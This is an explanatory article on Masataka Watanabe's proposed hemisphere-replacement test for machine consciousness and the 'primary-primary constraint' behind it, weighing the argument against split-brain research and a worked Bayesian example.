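# The Primary-Primary Constraint: Inferring Where a Conscious Stream Resides

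## Why join a brain to a machine to find out whether the machine is conscious

The primary-primary constraint is a premise in a test for machine consciousness proposed by Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo. It concerns the two cerebral hemispheres, the left and right halves of the large, folded upper part of the brain. The premise is that each hemisphere hosts conscious vision of its own half of the visual scene, and neither merely supplies data to the other. Watanabe would replace one of a person's hemispheres with a machine. If the person still saw both halves as one scene, he would conclude that consciousness had arisen in the machine and joined the person's own. Nobody has carried out the test, which would need major brain surgery and hardware that does not yet exist. Watanabe proposes such a drastic test because he thinks no gentler method can work.

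### Subjective experience and streams

Watanabe uses "conscious" to refer to subjective experience, which is what seeing, hearing or thinking is like for the one who does it. In everyday speech the word can also mean awake, or attentive to something. In an interview with Shinsuke Tada (2022), he compared a brain with a digital camera. Both can detect a face and drive a lens to focus on it, but with the brain, somebody also sees the face.

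An illusion called binocular rivalry helps to distinguish processing from experience. When a person's left eye is shown vertical stripes and the right eye horizontal stripes, the person sees one pattern for a few seconds and then the other, although neither picture has changed. Watanabe described to Tada how his mentor, Nikos Logothetis, recorded neural activity in monkeys while the animals reported which picture they were seeing. The visual cortex, the part of the hemispheres that handles sight, processed both pictures, including the one the monkey was not reporting. Watanabe infers that processing and experience are different things. The recordings more securely support a weaker claim, that some visual processing happens without experience. Experience might still be a particular kind of processing.

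Experiences also come in groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) gives the example of Mary, a driver waiting at a red light. She feels the warmth of the steering wheel, hears a song on the radio and thinks that it is a good day, and these experiences seem to her to form a single whole. A passenger may hear the same song, but nobody has both Mary's feeling of warmth and the passenger's experience of the song. A stream of consciousness is a succession of experiences that belong together in this way as one subject's. William James studied his own stream in the late nineteenth century through introspection, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes can easily lead to contradictory conclusions. Watanabe's test raises the questions of whether the machine has a stream at all and whether that stream has become part of the subject's.

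### Why behaviour and inspection may both fail

Philosophers have a standard objection to judging whether a machine is conscious by watching what it does or talking to it. They imagine a philosophical zombie, a being that looks and behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. If such a being is possible, no amount of watching could distinguish it from a conscious one. A less exotic form of the objection appears in Tada's interview with Watanabe on the official website of the *Dragon Ball* comics and cartoons. Tada asked about the androids in the story, some of which show fear in battle. Watanabe answered that an android's maker might have programmed the display of fear, or the android might have learned to mimic it.

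Conversation has the same problem. In the Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a program. According to Scientific American's *A Test for Consciousness*, a program that the judge cannot tell from a person has shown that it is at least as intelligent as one. The test therefore measures intelligence rather than consciousness. The host of the podcast Mindscape, introducing an interview with the philosopher Ned Block, observed that language models now imitate human conversation extremely well, but that most people would still not judge them conscious.

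Watanabe argues that looking inside the machine would not reveal experience, because looking inside a brain would not either. As he told Tada, a slice of brain under a microscope is an electric circuit, and nothing in it suggests that its owner ever saw anything. People know that brains give rise to experience because each of them has a brain. Inferring experience from a machine's wiring would require a theory of which wiring matters, and scientists have not agreed on one. For this reason, Comșa (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that the direct question of whether AI systems can be conscious is currently intractable, and that researchers would do better to study why people perceive AI as conscious.

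Researchers dispute the experiments that might have picked out the right theory. According to The Brighter Side's *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?*, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and his colleagues argue in *Neuron* that common methods, such as binocular rivalry, often change more than experience. Keeping a picture out of awareness also tends to weaken the brain's processing of it. A difference in brain activity between seen and unseen pictures may then reflect how strongly the brain processed them.

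Watanabe's laboratory at the University of Tokyo goes further than Comșa or Lau. On its research page, the laboratory says that neither outside observation nor inspection of internal mechanisms can test whether a machine is conscious, which leaves "making use of subjectivity" as the only method. Comșa and Lau describe the present state of the science, which a well-supported theory could change. Watanabe answers that no theory will become well supported until researchers can test it on something they can build and alter.

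*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) discusses a thought experiment, popularised by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which digital equivalents replace a person's neurons one at a time while the person's behaviour stays the same. Consciousness might vanish suddenly at some threshold, fade gradually, or persist to the end. Functionalists, who hold that what a system does settles whether it is conscious, must expect consciousness to persist. But in all three cases the person keeps insisting that he is conscious, because his behaviour doesn't change, and by the end the only witness is the machine whose consciousness is in doubt. Watanabe's proposal leaves half of the brain biological, and its owner is supposed to serve as the witness.

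### Half a brain for half a scene

Halfway is a natural place to stop because the brain divides vision between its two hemispheres. A person's visual field consists of a left and a right half-field, which meet at the point where the person is looking. The neuroscientist Christof Koch explains in *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness* that the visual cortex in each hemisphere represents the half-field on the opposite side.

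When someone looks steadily at a mark on a wall, light from a cup to the left of the mark enters both eyes and lands on the right-hand side of each retina. Nerve fibres from there lead to the right hemisphere, which therefore processes the cup first. This happens even with the left eye shut, because the hemisphere depends on which side of the scene the cup is on, not on which eye sees it. If the person now looks at a point to the left of the cup, the cup falls in the right half of the visual field and the left hemisphere processes it first. The viewer doesn't notice the switch between hemispheres and sees no seam down the middle of the room. The hemispheres exchange signals, mostly through the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between them.

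Watanabe proposes to use this division by having surgeons replace one hemisphere, say the right, with an artificial one built on a hypothesis about how brains produce consciousness. An interface, hardware that carries signals both ways, would link it to the left hemisphere in place of the natural fibres. The subject would then look at the mark on the wall, with the cup to its left, and check whether the cup appeared in the same scene as everything on the right. Watanabe told Tada that, by the primary-primary constraint, a subject who saw both sides would have to conclude that consciousness had emerged in the machine and integrated with his or her own stream. He expects to begin with laboratory animals and says he intends to try it on himself eventually.

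### The history of the proposal and its name

Watanabe presented the idea twice in April 2014. At a consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona, he gave a talk called "A Turing test for visual qualia", qualia being the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. The abstract of his 30 April talk in Berkeley, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014), already contains most of the proposal. He would build candidate mechanisms of visual consciousness into an artificial hemisphere and test whether experience arose in the half of the visual field that the device handles. He took his inspiration from Roger Sperry's observation that split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, have two independent streams of consciousness. In Turing's test, the judge sits outside the machine and reads its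 messages, but in Watanabe's the judge is physically joined to the machine.

Watanabe set out the proposal in 2017 in a Japanese book, *Nō no ishiki, kikai no ishiki* ("Brain Consciousness, Machine Consciousness"). In December 2018 he co-founded a start-up, where he was also technical adviser. In a press release, the company reproduced the book's picture of a brain with one mechanical hemisphere and announced its aim of uploading human consciousness to machines within 20 years (MinD in a Device, 2019). Springer published the English version of the book, *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness* (Watanabe, 2022), in May 2022, with an added design for the interface.

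In the interview with Tada, published on 28 July 2022, Watanabe calls the two hemispheres a "primary-primary construct" and speaks of the "primary-primary constraint". The exact phrase is rare, and his usual term is "master-master". In the abstract for a lecture announced for March 2020 at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST, *Career Exploration*, 2020), he wrote that the test is valid under a "widely believed assumption" that the intact brain works as a master-master system for visual consciousness. The Berkeley abstract also based the test on a widely believed assumption about the connections between the hemispheres, but did not give it a label. It is hard to tell from either abstract how widely neuroscientists hold the assumption, since both cite only Watanabe's own work.

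Watanabe's laboratory page also uses "master-master", as does his University of Tokyo faculty page, *Unraveling the Neural Mechanism of Consciousness via Development of Machine Consciousness*, which describes a stream of consciousness emerging in the artificial hemisphere "as a 'master'". The catalogue summary of his 2022 book mentions "a method to test machine consciousness" but uses neither label. The different wording in the interview may come from translation, since the *Dragon Ball* site includes machine-translated texts. It may also reflect a change among engineers, many of whom now write "primary" and "secondary" instead of "master" and "slave".

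Neither pair of words is ideal, because both suggest control. In engineering, a master device gives orders to the others. Watanabe's premise is about where experience occurs, and two hemispheres could each host experience even if one made most of the decisions. In a primary-primary arrangement, both linked systems host experience, while in a primary-secondary arrangement only one does and the other supplies it with data.

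Watanabe has kept returning to the proposal. In *AI consciousness and neuroscientifically plausible "seamless" mind-uploading* (2023), he judged that AI had probably not yet achieved consciousness and predicted that, with enough resources, it would. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), published in the Japanese journal *Kagaku tetsugaku*, he again recommended testing a machine by connecting it to one's own brain. The publications list of his laboratory at the University of Tokyo also includes a Japanese book on the brain science of consciousness from 2024 and two more from 2025, one of them written with Yukihiro Nobuhara. Ethicists have also taken an interest. In *Dystopia Ethics*, Ota (2024) describes a 2024–2026 Japanese research project in which Watanabe leads a group studying what transferring consciousness to a machine hemisphere would mean for personal identity.

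### Natural laws of consciousness

Most of the proposal's publicity has come from mind uploading, but Watanabe first wanted the test for a different purpose. Neuroscientists can describe the firing of neurons in detail without explaining why any experience goes with it. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap, or the hard problem of consciousness, and some of them think it can't be solved. In Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness*, Watanabe replies that every science rests on natural laws, such as the constancy of the speed of light. He says a science of consciousness also needs a law, an experimentally verifiable rule that links some aspect of neural activity to subjective experience. In his view, the gap and the hard problem disappear once scientists accept this.

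Philosophers who take the hard problem seriously are unlikely to agree. A law of this kind would specify which neural activity comes with experience but leave open why it does. Watanabe can answer that physicists also accept their basic laws without knowing why they hold, because the laws' predictions come out right. That answer makes the case for his law depend entirely on testing. His model is Arthur Eddington, the astronomer whose 1919 observations of starlight bending near the Sun supported Einstein's theory of relativity. But other astronomers could measure Eddington's photographic plates, while the decisive observation in Watanabe's test would be one person's experience.

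Watanabe has proposed at least two candidate laws. In the Berkeley abstract, he divided neural activity into its average over time and the irregular fluctuation around that average. In his account, the average supplies the content of consciousness, what the person sees, and the fluctuation is consciousness itself. The fluctuation is chaotic in the mathematical sense, so a small local change alters the activity of the whole system, and Watanabe used this to explain why experience seems unified. By the time of the start-up's press release, the leading candidate was a "generative model", a neural algorithm that produces a kind of virtual reality inside the brain. Input from the senses keeps this virtual reality matched to the world while a person is awake, but does not constrain it in dreams.

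Machines are better than biological brains for deciding between such candidates, because experimenters can freely rebuild a machine with one ingredient left out. Watanabe calls this approach "analysis by synthesis". His laboratory plans to simulate a large network of neurons that communicate in brief pulses, as real ones do. It would start from wiring diagrams of actual brains and train the network according to a hypothesis such as the generative model. Objective measurements would then show whether the network recognises objects and whether its activity resembles the noisy activity of a mammal's brain, but Watanabe needs the joined brain to find out whether the network consciously sees anything. He told Research Features that building conscious machines without such a test would be like trying to develop an aircraft on the airless Moon, where no prototype could fly.

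The Berkeley abstract also describes a smaller experiment on animals with two biological hemispheres. Experimenters would cut the natural connection between the hemispheres and replace it with an artificial one that could filter out the fluctuation. If an animal could match objects across the two half-fields through the full connection but failed with the filter on, Watanabe would count that as strong support for the fluctuation hypothesis. But matching is behaviour, so success would show only that useful information had crossed between the hemispheres, and a zombie could presumably do as much. The version with a human subject is meant to avoid this problem, because the subject would know at first hand whether the machine's half of the scene was visible. A blank half would be hard to interpret, since a faulty interface could cause it as easily as a false law. A visible half would support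 the law only if the biological hemisphere could not have produced the whole scene by itself from the machine's data, and the primary-primary constraint is supposed to ensure that it could not.

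## What the constraint says and how the inference runs

Under Watanabe's constraint, if two linked hemispheres together let a person see both half-fields as one scene, then each hemisphere hosts the experience of its own half. Watanabe told Tada that the two halves "somehow" combine. He leaves open how they do so, and the constraint does not depend on the answer.

In a primary-secondary arrangement, the right hemisphere would work out the edges, colour and position of the cup to the left of the mark and send the results to the left hemisphere, which would host the experience of the cup and of everything else. The person would see the same room as before and describe it in the same words. So nobody can tell which arrangement holds by looking around a room or by asking someone what they see.

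People with cochlear implants already live with a machine in a primary-secondary arrangement. The implant turns sound into electrical pulses on the auditory nerve, and its wearer hears voices, but hardly anyone concludes that the implant hears them too. Watanabe seems to have had such devices in mind in Berkeley, where he contrasted his artificial hemisphere with "modern neurosynthetic devices". If connecting a device gives a person new experiences, the simplest explanation is that the brain has those experiences and the device sends it signals. Watanabe needs the constraint to rule out that explanation for an artificial hemisphere.

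### The argument in four steps

Watanabe's argument gets from a positive result to a conscious machine like this:

1. In a person with an intact brain, each hemisphere hosts experience of the opposite half-field.
2. The person sees one whole scene because the link between the hemispheres joins two such streams.
3. A subject with a machine in place of the right hemisphere sees both half-fields as one scene.
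4. Therefore the machine hosts a stream that covers the left half-field, and this stream has joined the subject's own.

The claim about each hemisphere comes from Sperry's work on split-brain patients, and researchers still disagree about what these patients show. The 2020 review *Split-Brain* says it is unsettled whether each hemisphere supports a conscious agent of its own. *Split brain* (2017) reports tests of two patients and concludes that the surgery divides perception but not consciousness.

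Even if Sperry was right, his split-brain patients could show only that a hemisphere hosts a stream when it is cut off from the other. The argument needs both hemispheres to host streams while they are connected. Watanabe's wording varies on this point. His University of Tokyo laboratory page describes the interface as integrating "two potentially independent streams", and Research Features describes intact brains as "not so far from" the split condition. In the OIST abstract, he assumes outright that the intact brain is a master-master system. The weaker phrases allow that the connected hemispheres host a single stream together and neither hosts one by itself.

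He has also varied how strongly he states the conclusion. In the 2019 press release from MinD in a Device, a subject who sees both halves "may conclude" that consciousness resides in the machine. The 2020 lecture abstract uses "can", the 2022 interview uses "would need to", and his undated University of Tokyo faculty profile, *WATANABE Masataka*, uses "must". None of these summaries adds a premise to support the stronger wording. "Must" is justified only if joining two streams is the only way to put both halves into one scene.

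### A fact about brains or a rule for any linked pair

Whether anything else could do so depends on how general the constraint is. It might be a fact only about human biology, that people see a whole scene because two conscious hemispheres have joined. Or it might be a general rule that whenever any two linked systems yield sight of a whole scene, both are conscious, whatever they are made of. The biological reading could be true even if the general one is false. Similarly, birds fly by flapping their wings, but we can't infer that an airliner flaps its wings from the fact that it flies.

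All the evidence Watanabe cites for the constraint concerns brains. Sperry's patients had two biological hemispheres, and the assumption in the OIST abstract is explicitly about the "intact non-split brain". The test subject would have one biological hemisphere and a machine. To conclude that the machine hosts a stream, Watanabe needs the general rule, or at least a version that covers one human hemisphere joined to a device.

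Watanabe outlined a way to close this gap in the Berkeley abstract. He would make the interface mimic the natural wiring between the hemispheres, and he argued that "authentic and fine-grained" experience could then arise only if the device generated a stream. He seems to reason from the limited traffic that the left hemisphere has always received from the right. Suppose that traffic was too thin for the left hemisphere to build a detailed picture of the cup by itself. If the machine sends the same kind of traffic along the same fibres, the left hemisphere still cannot build the picture, so a subject's detailed experience of the cup must be due to something on the machine's side.

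This is a better argument than an appeal to the general rule, because it depends only on what one human hemisphere can do with a given set of signals. It still works only if the natural signals between hemispheres carry as little information as Watanabe supposes, which would have to be measured, and if the machine sends only signals like those. According to the University of Tokyo profile, the proposed interface would write to every connecting fibre independently. The hardware would therefore allow a machine to send signals that no right hemisphere ever sent, including a much fuller picture of its half of the visual field.

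The argument also assumes that the remaining hemisphere keeps its old limits, but brains reorganise after injury, and this one would have lost half its cortex. In an intact brain, the left hemisphere may produce no experience of the cup only because the right hemisphere already does. That would be poor evidence about what the left hemisphere could do without the right. Even if the biological reading is true, it describes only how hemispheres normally work, so it doesn't establish the limit on their abilities that Watanabe needs.

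Watanabe also proposed a stricter test, based on "neuronal stimulus-invariance", the tendency of a neuron to respond alike to a range of different stimuli. Because of this tendency, two slightly different cups might produce identical signals across the link. If the machine hosted experience, he wrote, experimenters should be able to find two objects in its half-field that the subject could tell apart by sight even though the interface's signals for them were identical. No cochlear implant could pass this test, because its wearer cannot hear a difference between two sounds that the implant codes in the same way.

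The subject also has to report the difference, which is a problem because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. In this example that hemisphere is the biological one, and its report would have to reflect information that never reached it. Watanabe conceded that this was "clearly violating the law of physics" but suggested that it probably happens in intact brains anyway. If the laws of physics hold, the stricter test should fail even with a conscious machine. Only the ordinary positive result would then be possible, and the signals crossing the interface might be enough to explain everything the subject reports in that case.

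### When the machine's half stays blank

If the subject sees the right half of the room and nothing to the left of the mark, the machine may not be conscious, or the link may have failed. The laboratory proposes to cut three bundles of fibres, the corpus callosum and the smaller anterior and posterior commissures, and insert a flat array with electrodes on both faces. A coating of biological tissue would encourage the cut fibres to regrow onto the array. According to the University of Tokyo page, the aim is to read from and write into all the fibres needed to join the two streams. Some fibres might never regrow, or might attach in the wrong places and scramble the signals about the cup.

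In that case the machine could be conscious without the subject being able to tell. On Watanabe's own account of split-brain patients, a hemisphere that loses its connection to the other keeps its stream. A conscious machine behind a broken interface would likewise keep its stream, but its half of the room would be missing from the subject's experience, just as it would be if the machine experienced nothing.

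The device might also be flawed, so a team that had found the true law of consciousness could still end up with a blank half-field. Watanabe told Research Features that the hardware could be ready "in a decade or so" and that the real challenge would be tuning the simulated network until it behaved like a mammal's brain. Training might take a lifetime's worth of video, and Watanabe allows that the network may need a body, in which case its builders would give it a virtual one.

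Experimenters could remove part of the ambiguity with a control. Watanabe designed the animal experiment in the Berkeley abstract to test his fluctuation hypothesis, but it would also test the artificial link. If the animals could still match objects across the two half-fields, the link would be good enough for that task, and the device would become a more likely cause of a later blank. With a human, surgeons could in principle first fit the interface between the volunteer's own two hemispheres and ask whether the room still looked whole before replacing a hemisphere.

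Without such controls, the test is badly suited to choosing between candidate laws of consciousness, because choosing requires rejecting bad hypotheses as well as supporting good ones. A researcher could always attribute a blank to the surgery, the interface or the training instead of rejecting a favourite law.

### Contributing to a stream, hosting one, and hosting one alone

A positive result is also ambiguous, because "the machine is conscious" can mean several things. The weakest meaning is that the machine contributes to somebody's stream. *Mindmelding*, a paper on connected brains, gives an example in which signals from person A's optic nerves run into person B's visual system, so that B literally sees through A's eyes. A's eyes contribute to B's experience, but they don't experience anything.

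In the paper's next case, an experimenter connects, fibre by fibre, A's temporal lobes at the sides of the brain to B's prefrontal lobes at the front. B might then share A's conscious representations, but it is hard to say whether A's tissue would be supplying input to B's stream, as the eyes did, or hosting part of it. The same difficulty would arise with an artificial hemisphere. Even without the constraint, we can conclude that the machine contributes to the subject's stream if the subject truly sees the cup and does so because the machine processed it.

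Using the general form of the constraint, Watanabe can also claim that the machine hosts a conscious stream while it is linked to the brain.

A still stronger claim is that the machine would host a stream on its own after the link was cut. Mind uploading depends on this claim. Research Features describes a final stage in which the biological hemispheres close down and consciousness "will seamlessly continue" in two mechanical ones. Ethical discussions of uploading often start from that point. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* imagines a patient, C, whose consciousness runs on an artificial substrate after his body has been buried, and asks whether C has survived. The example stipulates that the substrate supports conscious activity.

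MinD in a Device compared uploading to living on after a stroke destroys one hemisphere. The comparison assumes that the machine's stream would continue without the brain, which the test would not establish. A stroke survivor still has a biological hemisphere and the rest of the brain around it, and doctors have good reason to think that such a person is conscious. The test would examine the machine only while it was attached to a living brain, and the machine's stream might depend on something the brain supplied.

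*An information integration theory of consciousness* ties consciousness to how far a system integrates information, a quantity it writes as Φ (phi). In the paper's simplified model, two sets of elements stand for the hemispheres. While connections join them, they form a single "main complex" with a high Φ. Cutting the connections leaves two smaller complexes, one for each hemisphere. On this account, the intact pair hosts consciousness as a whole, which is neither a primary-primary nor a primary-secondary arrangement. A subject's positive report would at most indicate that the machine had become part of one larger host. Whether the machine would remain conscious alone would depend on how well its parts were connected to one another. If they were connected mainly through the biological half, cutting the link could leave no complex of any size on the machine's side.

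### What a positive report is worth

After a positive report, even the claim that the machine hosts a stream while linked will remain uncertain. *Test for consciousness beyond consensus cases* defines a consciousness test as a procedure that looks for properties that would justify higher credence that a system is conscious, and calls all such tests defeasible. The credences below are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show which part of the argument most affects the conclusion.

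Suppose there are four possibilities before the test. In the first (probability 0.2), the machine hosts a stream that can join the subject's, and the chance of a positive report is 0.9. In the second (0.5), the machine hosts no stream, and the biological hemisphere sees everything by using the machine's data. The chance of a positive report is then 0.6, lower than in the first case on the guess that a scene built from another system's data might look patchy. In the third (0.1), nobody sees the machine's half, but the subject is disposed to report it anyway, so the chance is 0.9. In the fourth (0.2), nobody sees it and the subject will report nothing there, so the chance is 0.

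To get the probabilities after a positive report, Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the report under that hypothesis, then divides each product by the sum of the products. The products are 0.18, 0.30, 0.09 and 0, which add up to 0.57. The probability of a machine stream is therefore 0.18 divided by 0.57, or about 0.32.

| Possibility | Before the report | After the report | With the constraint | With false reports also excluded |
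|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine hosts a stream | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| The biological hemisphere sees everything | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| The report is false | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0 |
| There is no report | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The report alone raises the probability of a machine stream only from one in five to about one in three. It also raises the probability of the rival explanations, because they predict a positive report too. The most likely explanation is still that the biological hemisphere does all the seeing.

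If the constraint holds for machines, a biological hemisphere could hardly ever produce a whole scene from an unconscious partner's data. If the chance of a positive report in that case falls from 0.6 to 0.05, which leaves a little room for error, the products become 0.18, 0.025 and 0.09, and the probability of a machine stream rises to 0.61. Most of the remaining doubt comes from false reports, including sincere mistakes. False reports are a familiar worry in tests that join chips to brains. In *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) examine the Chip Test, in which a chip replaces part of a person's brain and the person checks whether any experience has gone missing. They call Schneider's tests "promising but flawed".

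Excluding false reports would bring the machine stream to 0.88 with the constraint but only to 0.38 without it. In this example, then, the constraint matters much more than a guarantee that the subject is right about what he or she sees.

The 0.05 assumes the general reading of the constraint, however. Someone who is sure that human hemispheres are primary-primary, but gives only even odds that the rule extends to a machine, should average 0.05 and 0.6. The machine stream then has a probability of about 0.42, with false reports still possible. The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who started the machine stream at 0.01, and moved the difference to the case of no report, would finish at about 0.26 even with the constraint at full strength and false reports excluded.

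The same method shows that a negative result is weaker evidence when the link may be faulty. The original figures, which treat the link as almost certain to work, imply that a negative report would cut the probability of a machine stream from 0.2 to about 0.05. If the link worked only one time in three, and no positive report could occur without it, the chance of a positive report under each hypothesis would fall to a third of its original value. A negative report would then lower the probability of a machine stream only to about 0.17. A positive report would still raise it to 0.32, because dividing all the chances by three leaves their ratios unchanged.

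## Evidence that each hemisphere can hold its own stream

Watanabe bases the constraint on split-brain patients. Surgeons began cutting the corpus callosum around 1940 to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. The philosopher Tim Bayne notes in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008) that split-brain patients can drive and hold down jobs, and that early researchers were baffled to find no cognitive impairment.

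### A different word for each hemisphere

The effects appear when an experimenter controls what reaches each hemisphere. Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, describes a trial that Sperry reported in 1974. A patient keeps her eyes on a point between two screens, which also hide her hands. The experimenter flashes the word "key" on the left screen and "ring" on the right for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for her to move her eyes and bring either word into the other half-field. When the experimenter asks what she saw, she says "ring" and denies seeing another word. The experimenter then tells her to pick out the matching object with her left hand. She passes over a ring and a keyring and chooses a key, but says it is a ring when the experimenter asks what she has picked.

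The word "ring" went to her left hemisphere, which controls her speech and her right hand. The word "key" went to her right hemisphere, which controls her left hand but cannot speak. Each word guided some of her behaviour, but the compound "key-ring", which anyone with an intact brain would have read, guided none.

Sperry concluded in 1968 that the surgery caused "an apparent doubling in most realms of conscious awareness" (quoted in Uddin, 2025, *What we (can) know about consciousness*). Each hemisphere seemed to him to have its own sensations, perceptions and impulses to act. He thought the right hemisphere was a second conscious entity, running in parallel with the dominant stream in the left.

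Others, including the neurophysiologist John Eccles, held that only the speaking hemisphere is conscious. If they were right, the constraint would fail, because the right hemisphere would process half of the scene without experiencing any of it. Bayne replies that consciousness can't require speech, since infants are conscious before they can talk. Lövgren compares the split-brain patient with people who have blindsight, who deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can guess above chance what is there. One thirsty blindsight patient could say where an object was but did not reach for it, although it was a glass of water. The split-brain patient did much more than guess, understanding the word "key" and using it to find the right object among several.

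The right hemisphere of a split-brain patient is probably conscious. But the evidence is the behaviour of her left hand, and Watanabe rejects behaviour as evidence of consciousness in machines. He can answer that the right hemisphere consists of the same kind of tissue as the left, whose experiences the patient can describe. That is a good reason to accept a biological hemisphere's behaviour as evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't apply to an artificial hemisphere.

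### Pinto's two patients

In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues questioned whether the textbook pattern holds for all patients. They tested two people, whom Discover identifies as DDC and DDV, after scans had confirmed that no connection remained through the corpus callosum. They reported in *Split brain* that neither patient could compare a stimulus in one half-field with a stimulus in the other, as Sperry would have expected. But the patients knew when something had appeared anywhere in the visual field, and their responses did not follow the usual rule that only the left hand can answer for the left half-field. The team concluded that consciousness stays undivided.

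In the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto said he hoped to replicate the findings with more split-brain patients, although they are "rapidly decreasing in numbers". Pinto, Villa and colleagues defend the same view in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), where they argue that automatic visual processes are split in these patients while conscious ones remain unified.

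The neuroscientists Lukas Volz and Michael Gazzaniga, a former student of Sperry's, proposed a different explanation called cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up information from behaviour that the other produces. *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (Blackmon 2016) recounts an unusually visible example from a patient known as Joe. Joe saw "toad" on the left and "stool" on the right, and his left hand drew a toad. He then said "stool" aloud, which his right hemisphere could hear, and his left hand drew a three-legged stool. A slight movement of the head or eyes might carry a simpler message without anyone noticing.

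Cross-cueing would explain why DDC and DDV could detect a stimulus on either side but could not compare two stimuli. Comparing stimuli requires more detail than detecting one, for which a small cue is enough. Pinto and colleagues replied that Volz and Gazzaniga had no substantial evidence for this explanation. Some information might also cross through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that the surgery leaves intact.

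If Pinto is right, cutting the corpus callosum does not produce the two streams that, according to the constraint, the callosum normally joins. That would be a serious problem for Watanabe. Even if Pinto is wrong, his patients show that awareness of something on the left is a poor criterion for a positive result. The test should at least require a subject with an artificial hemisphere to compare the cup on the left with another on the right.

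### A centimetre of remaining fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) added to the dispute with *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, a study of four patients in Germany. Three had a completely severed corpus callosum. The surgeon of the fourth, a man they call BT, had meant to cut the whole callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming dangerously congested (Fernandez 2025, *New findings in split-brain science*). About a centimetre remained of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, which neuroscientists associate mainly with vision. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected BT to combine what he saw on each side but not what he felt with each hand.

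The patients took simple bedside tests. An experimenter held up fingers in one half-field while the patient looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many there were. In another version, fingers appeared on both sides and the patient said whether the numbers matched. The experimenter also touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to indicate the same place on that hand or the corresponding place on the other. The patient also tried to name everyday objects, such as a spoon, by feeling them with one hand. In the table, the first score in each pair is for trials that one hemisphere could manage alone, and the second is for trials that required both.

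| Test | BT, splenium spared | NR, complete cut | TJ, complete cut | LJ, complete cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers on the right; on the left | 4/4; 4/4 | 4/5; 2/5 | 3/3; 0/3 | not tested |
| Matching the number of fingers on both sides | 9/10 | 4/10 | not tested | 2/4 |
| Locating a touch on the same hand; on the other | 10/10; 10/10 | 7/8; 3/8 | 26/26; 4/30 | 3/4; 0/3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand; in the left | 5/5; 4/5 | 5/5; 3/5 | 6/6; 0/1 | 4/5; 1/5 |

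BT showed no disconnection on any test, including tests of touch. He copied patterns with coloured blocks and followed spoken instructions equally well with either hand. TJ, by contrast, insisted that she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand, although she had no trouble locating touches within that hand. With the blocks, her right hand could not even form a two-by-two square, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then made most of the patterns quickly.

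In a companion study the same year, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues scanned the patients' brains to measure functional connectivity, the tendency of activity in different regions to rise and fall together. Complete callosotomy had disrupted it widely between the hemispheres, but it remained widespread in patients with some spared fibres, including BT. Michael Miller, a senior member of the team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Fernandez that some of BT's networks seemed to take an unusual route from the front of the brain to the back, possibly to cross at the remnant.

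BT is only one patient, and some of the scores come from very few trials. His score on the naming test differs from NR's by one object, yet his counts as success and NR's as chance. The touch results are much more convincing, especially TJ's 4 out of 30.

BT also had more time to recover. His first tests came almost six years after surgery, while the others' came between six months and just under three years after. Earlier patients with only a splenium showed some deficits when researchers tested them within six months. Miller suspects the reorganisation happens in the first year, which would have given TJ and LJ time for it too. Bekir and colleagues therefore think the splenium made the difference. Nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so they can't tell whether he recovered from a disconnection or never had one.

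Bekir and colleagues also present their three complete cases as evidence against Pinto, since all three showed the classical pattern. But the finger-counting test required a spoken answer, and the experimenters did not ask patients to answer with the left hand. The test shows that NR and TJ couldn't reliably report a number from the left half-field, but not whether they knew something had appeared there, which was Pinto's more surprising claim.

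Miller suggested to Fernandez that a connection at the back of the brain may be all that unified consciousness needs. But the bedside tests measured only the ability to use information from one side in a response controlled by the other. BT should do well on them whether the remnant joins two streams or supplies data to one. Bekir and colleagues also allow that abstract concepts, rather than sensory input, may cross the splenium. BT's result is encouraging for Watanabe's engineers, who might not need to reconnect every fibre, but it provides almost no evidence for or against the constraint.

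### Could one stream take turns?

Bayne agrees with Pinto that split-brain patients keep a unified consciousness, but he explains it with a switch model, in which the patient has one stream that alternates between the hemispheres. She can be conscious of "key" or "ring", but not both at the same moment.

He bases the model largely on experiments by Jerre Levy and her colleagues, who showed patients pictures made from mismatched halves, such as half of one face joined to half of another. Patients pointed to a matching picture or named what they saw. On the vast majority of trials they gave a single answer, and nothing in their words or expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. At first Levy's group thought each hemisphere had seen its own half. Levy later asked why, in that case, the hemispheres never objected to each other's answers, and concluded that usually only one of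 them had consciously perceived anything.

The required response could change which half the patient saw. Naming favoured the right half-field, as did matching pictures by function, while matching them by appearance favoured the left. Bayne thinks the task draws attention to one hemisphere and consciousness follows. Attention does seem to remain partly shared between the hemispheres after surgery, since a demanding task for one can impair the other's performance.

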